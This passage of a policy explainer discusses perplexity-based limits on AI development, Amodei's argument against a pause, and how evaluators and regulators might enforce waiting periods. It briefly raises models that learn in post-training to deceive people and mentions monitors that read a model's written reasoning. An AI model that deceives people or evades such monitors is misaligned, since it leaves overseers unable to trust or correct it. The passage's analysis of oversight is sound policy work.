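| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The changes look small, but Pachocki associates them with very large changes in what the models could do. He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay below it until people reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

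Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute because it would reflect improvements to pretraining that don't require more compute. Pachocki thinks AI could discover many such improvements as soon as 2027. A company could then train a much better model with the same compute. An employee of METR who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, though he isn't sure it is exactly the right measure.

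### Why a prediction score may miss the danger

The score covers only pretraining. Thezvi observes that it differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although OpenAI's models had improved enormously through post-training and longer reasoning. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges the problem. If perplexity became the only limit, companies would also have a strong incentive to focus on the stages it doesn't measure.

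Perplexity scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats "moonlight" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, while another divides it into "moon" and "light" and gives each part 1/4. Both models give the whole word the same probability, but their perplexities on it are 16 and 4.

Companies can avoid this by measuring uncertainty per byte of text instead of per token. They also need to use the same test data. Microsoft used OpenAI's data with permission and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The scores are comparable because both companies divide text the same way. But outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own scores, which come from predicting the company's internal code.

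A good score on code is also a poor guide to particular dangers. If Heron's developer removed dangerous biology from the training data, Heron would be much less useful to someone making a weapon, but its score on code would hardly change. Two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently if one had learnt in post-training to deceive people. The score also doesn't measure how far a model exceeds human intelligence, which OpenAI's first principle is supposed to limit.

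Even with perfect measurements, nobody would know where to set the limit. Pachocki says it wasn't clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores, and he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the plan doesn't specify the milestone required to pass the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it.

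Perplexity would work better as an alarm than as a measure of risk. If it fell sharply, a company could be required to stop and test its model thoroughly, even if nobody yet knew what the model could do. This would fit OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Seeing each company's progress over time would also be useful, even without comparing companies. Thezvi wants Anthropic to publish its scores, but thinks securities law may make this difficult until 14 December because Anthropic has just sold shares to the public.

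### Amodei's case against a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could be built safely.

The fear of authoritarian states is an argument against a pause that those states don't join. Thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. AI's benefits and Amodei's belief that AI can be made safe would still be reasons to hesitate, but Thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief or how he would discover that he was wrong.

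Amodei's principles could also lead to a long pause if an agency set strict thresholds and safety research stalled, so he seems to object mainly to a halt that would begin regardless of test results. A supporter of a moratorium might accept his framework if the thresholds were strict enough, as might a company that hoped they would be lax.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown (Lifland, 2026). If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

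Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Waiting periods and thresholds within the United States might provide enough time if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is, no national law can, because Chinese developers would catch up before the safety work was finished.

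Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied to Amodei's essay that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better. That criticism applies better to OpenAI's post, since Amodei was asking for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) also quotes Casar's demand to "ban AI too powerful for humans to control". OpenAI partly shares this view, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. But its proposal would let a developer go beyond each limit after demonstrating adequate safeguards, while Casar's permanent ban has no such exception.

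### Enforcement and access

Thezvi supports the five principles but doubts that the first three have enough force. He thinks xAI or Meta could easily produce a risk report that met the formal requirements without being honest about the danger. He accuses Anthropic of something similar because it wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate. Testing has the same weakness if nothing happens after a bad result. The power to block a model would address this if the agency were willing to use it against a large company.

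He also reports that companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them an employee's full access, partly to protect intellectual property. The concern is understandable, since an evaluator who knew Anthropic's training methods could be very valuable to a competitor. But the evaluators would be the main check on the waiting period, and they can't tell whether a model is helping to design its successor without seeing the design work. A law could give them access and punish them for leaking secrets, as bank supervision laws do in many countries.

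For now, the companies set their own pace. Thezvi reports that Anthropic, in the document it filed before selling shares, wrote that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". According to Diario TI, Amodei argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, so the rules have to be mandatory, as they are for aircraft and medicines. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so an American company that slows down alone may fall behind American rivals before it falls behind Chinese ones.

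### Protection for large companies, and the lead over China

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that regulating companies with "armies of lawyers" would let them write the rules and keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei would give officials the power to switch AI off but does not consider who controls those officials.

Le Pogam is right that embedded evaluators and licensed tests could be expensive for a company that had just reached the frontier. The waiting period might help such a company, though, because under Anthropic's version only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, so a competitor could catch up without waiting. His complaint about officials is harder to answer, because a regulator strong enough to stop a dangerous model could also stop a rival of the government's favourite company. A right of appeal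 and published reasons would reduce that risk.

The waits would also shorten the American lead over China. If a company made two large jumps in a year, as in the lower row of the waiting-period table, 90-day waits would set it back 162 days. If Chinese developers kept to their schedule, that would erase most of a six-month lead. Two small steps would set the company back 60 days. Amodei would try to preserve the lead through export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. These measures could allow the US to slow down modestly and stay ahead, but an agency that extended the waits for years would also need China's agreement.

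### How governments had responded by December 2026

President Trump responded to the September essay by calling the whole thing a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. Later that month, however, the White House agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and six companies signed the White House Accord. Amodei considers the accord a step towards embedded evaluators across the industry, but it is voluntary, so it can't impose a waiting period or keep a company below a threshold.

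In Congress, Lori Trahan's outline for a federal law already overlapped with Amodei's. Both include audits and would let states go further than federal law, though Amodei's would do so only in most areas. Amodei would also keep companies that complied with the law liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

None of the five principles had become federal law by early December. Until a law requires more, the 14-day wait remains voluntary, and Anthropic can shorten or drop it.
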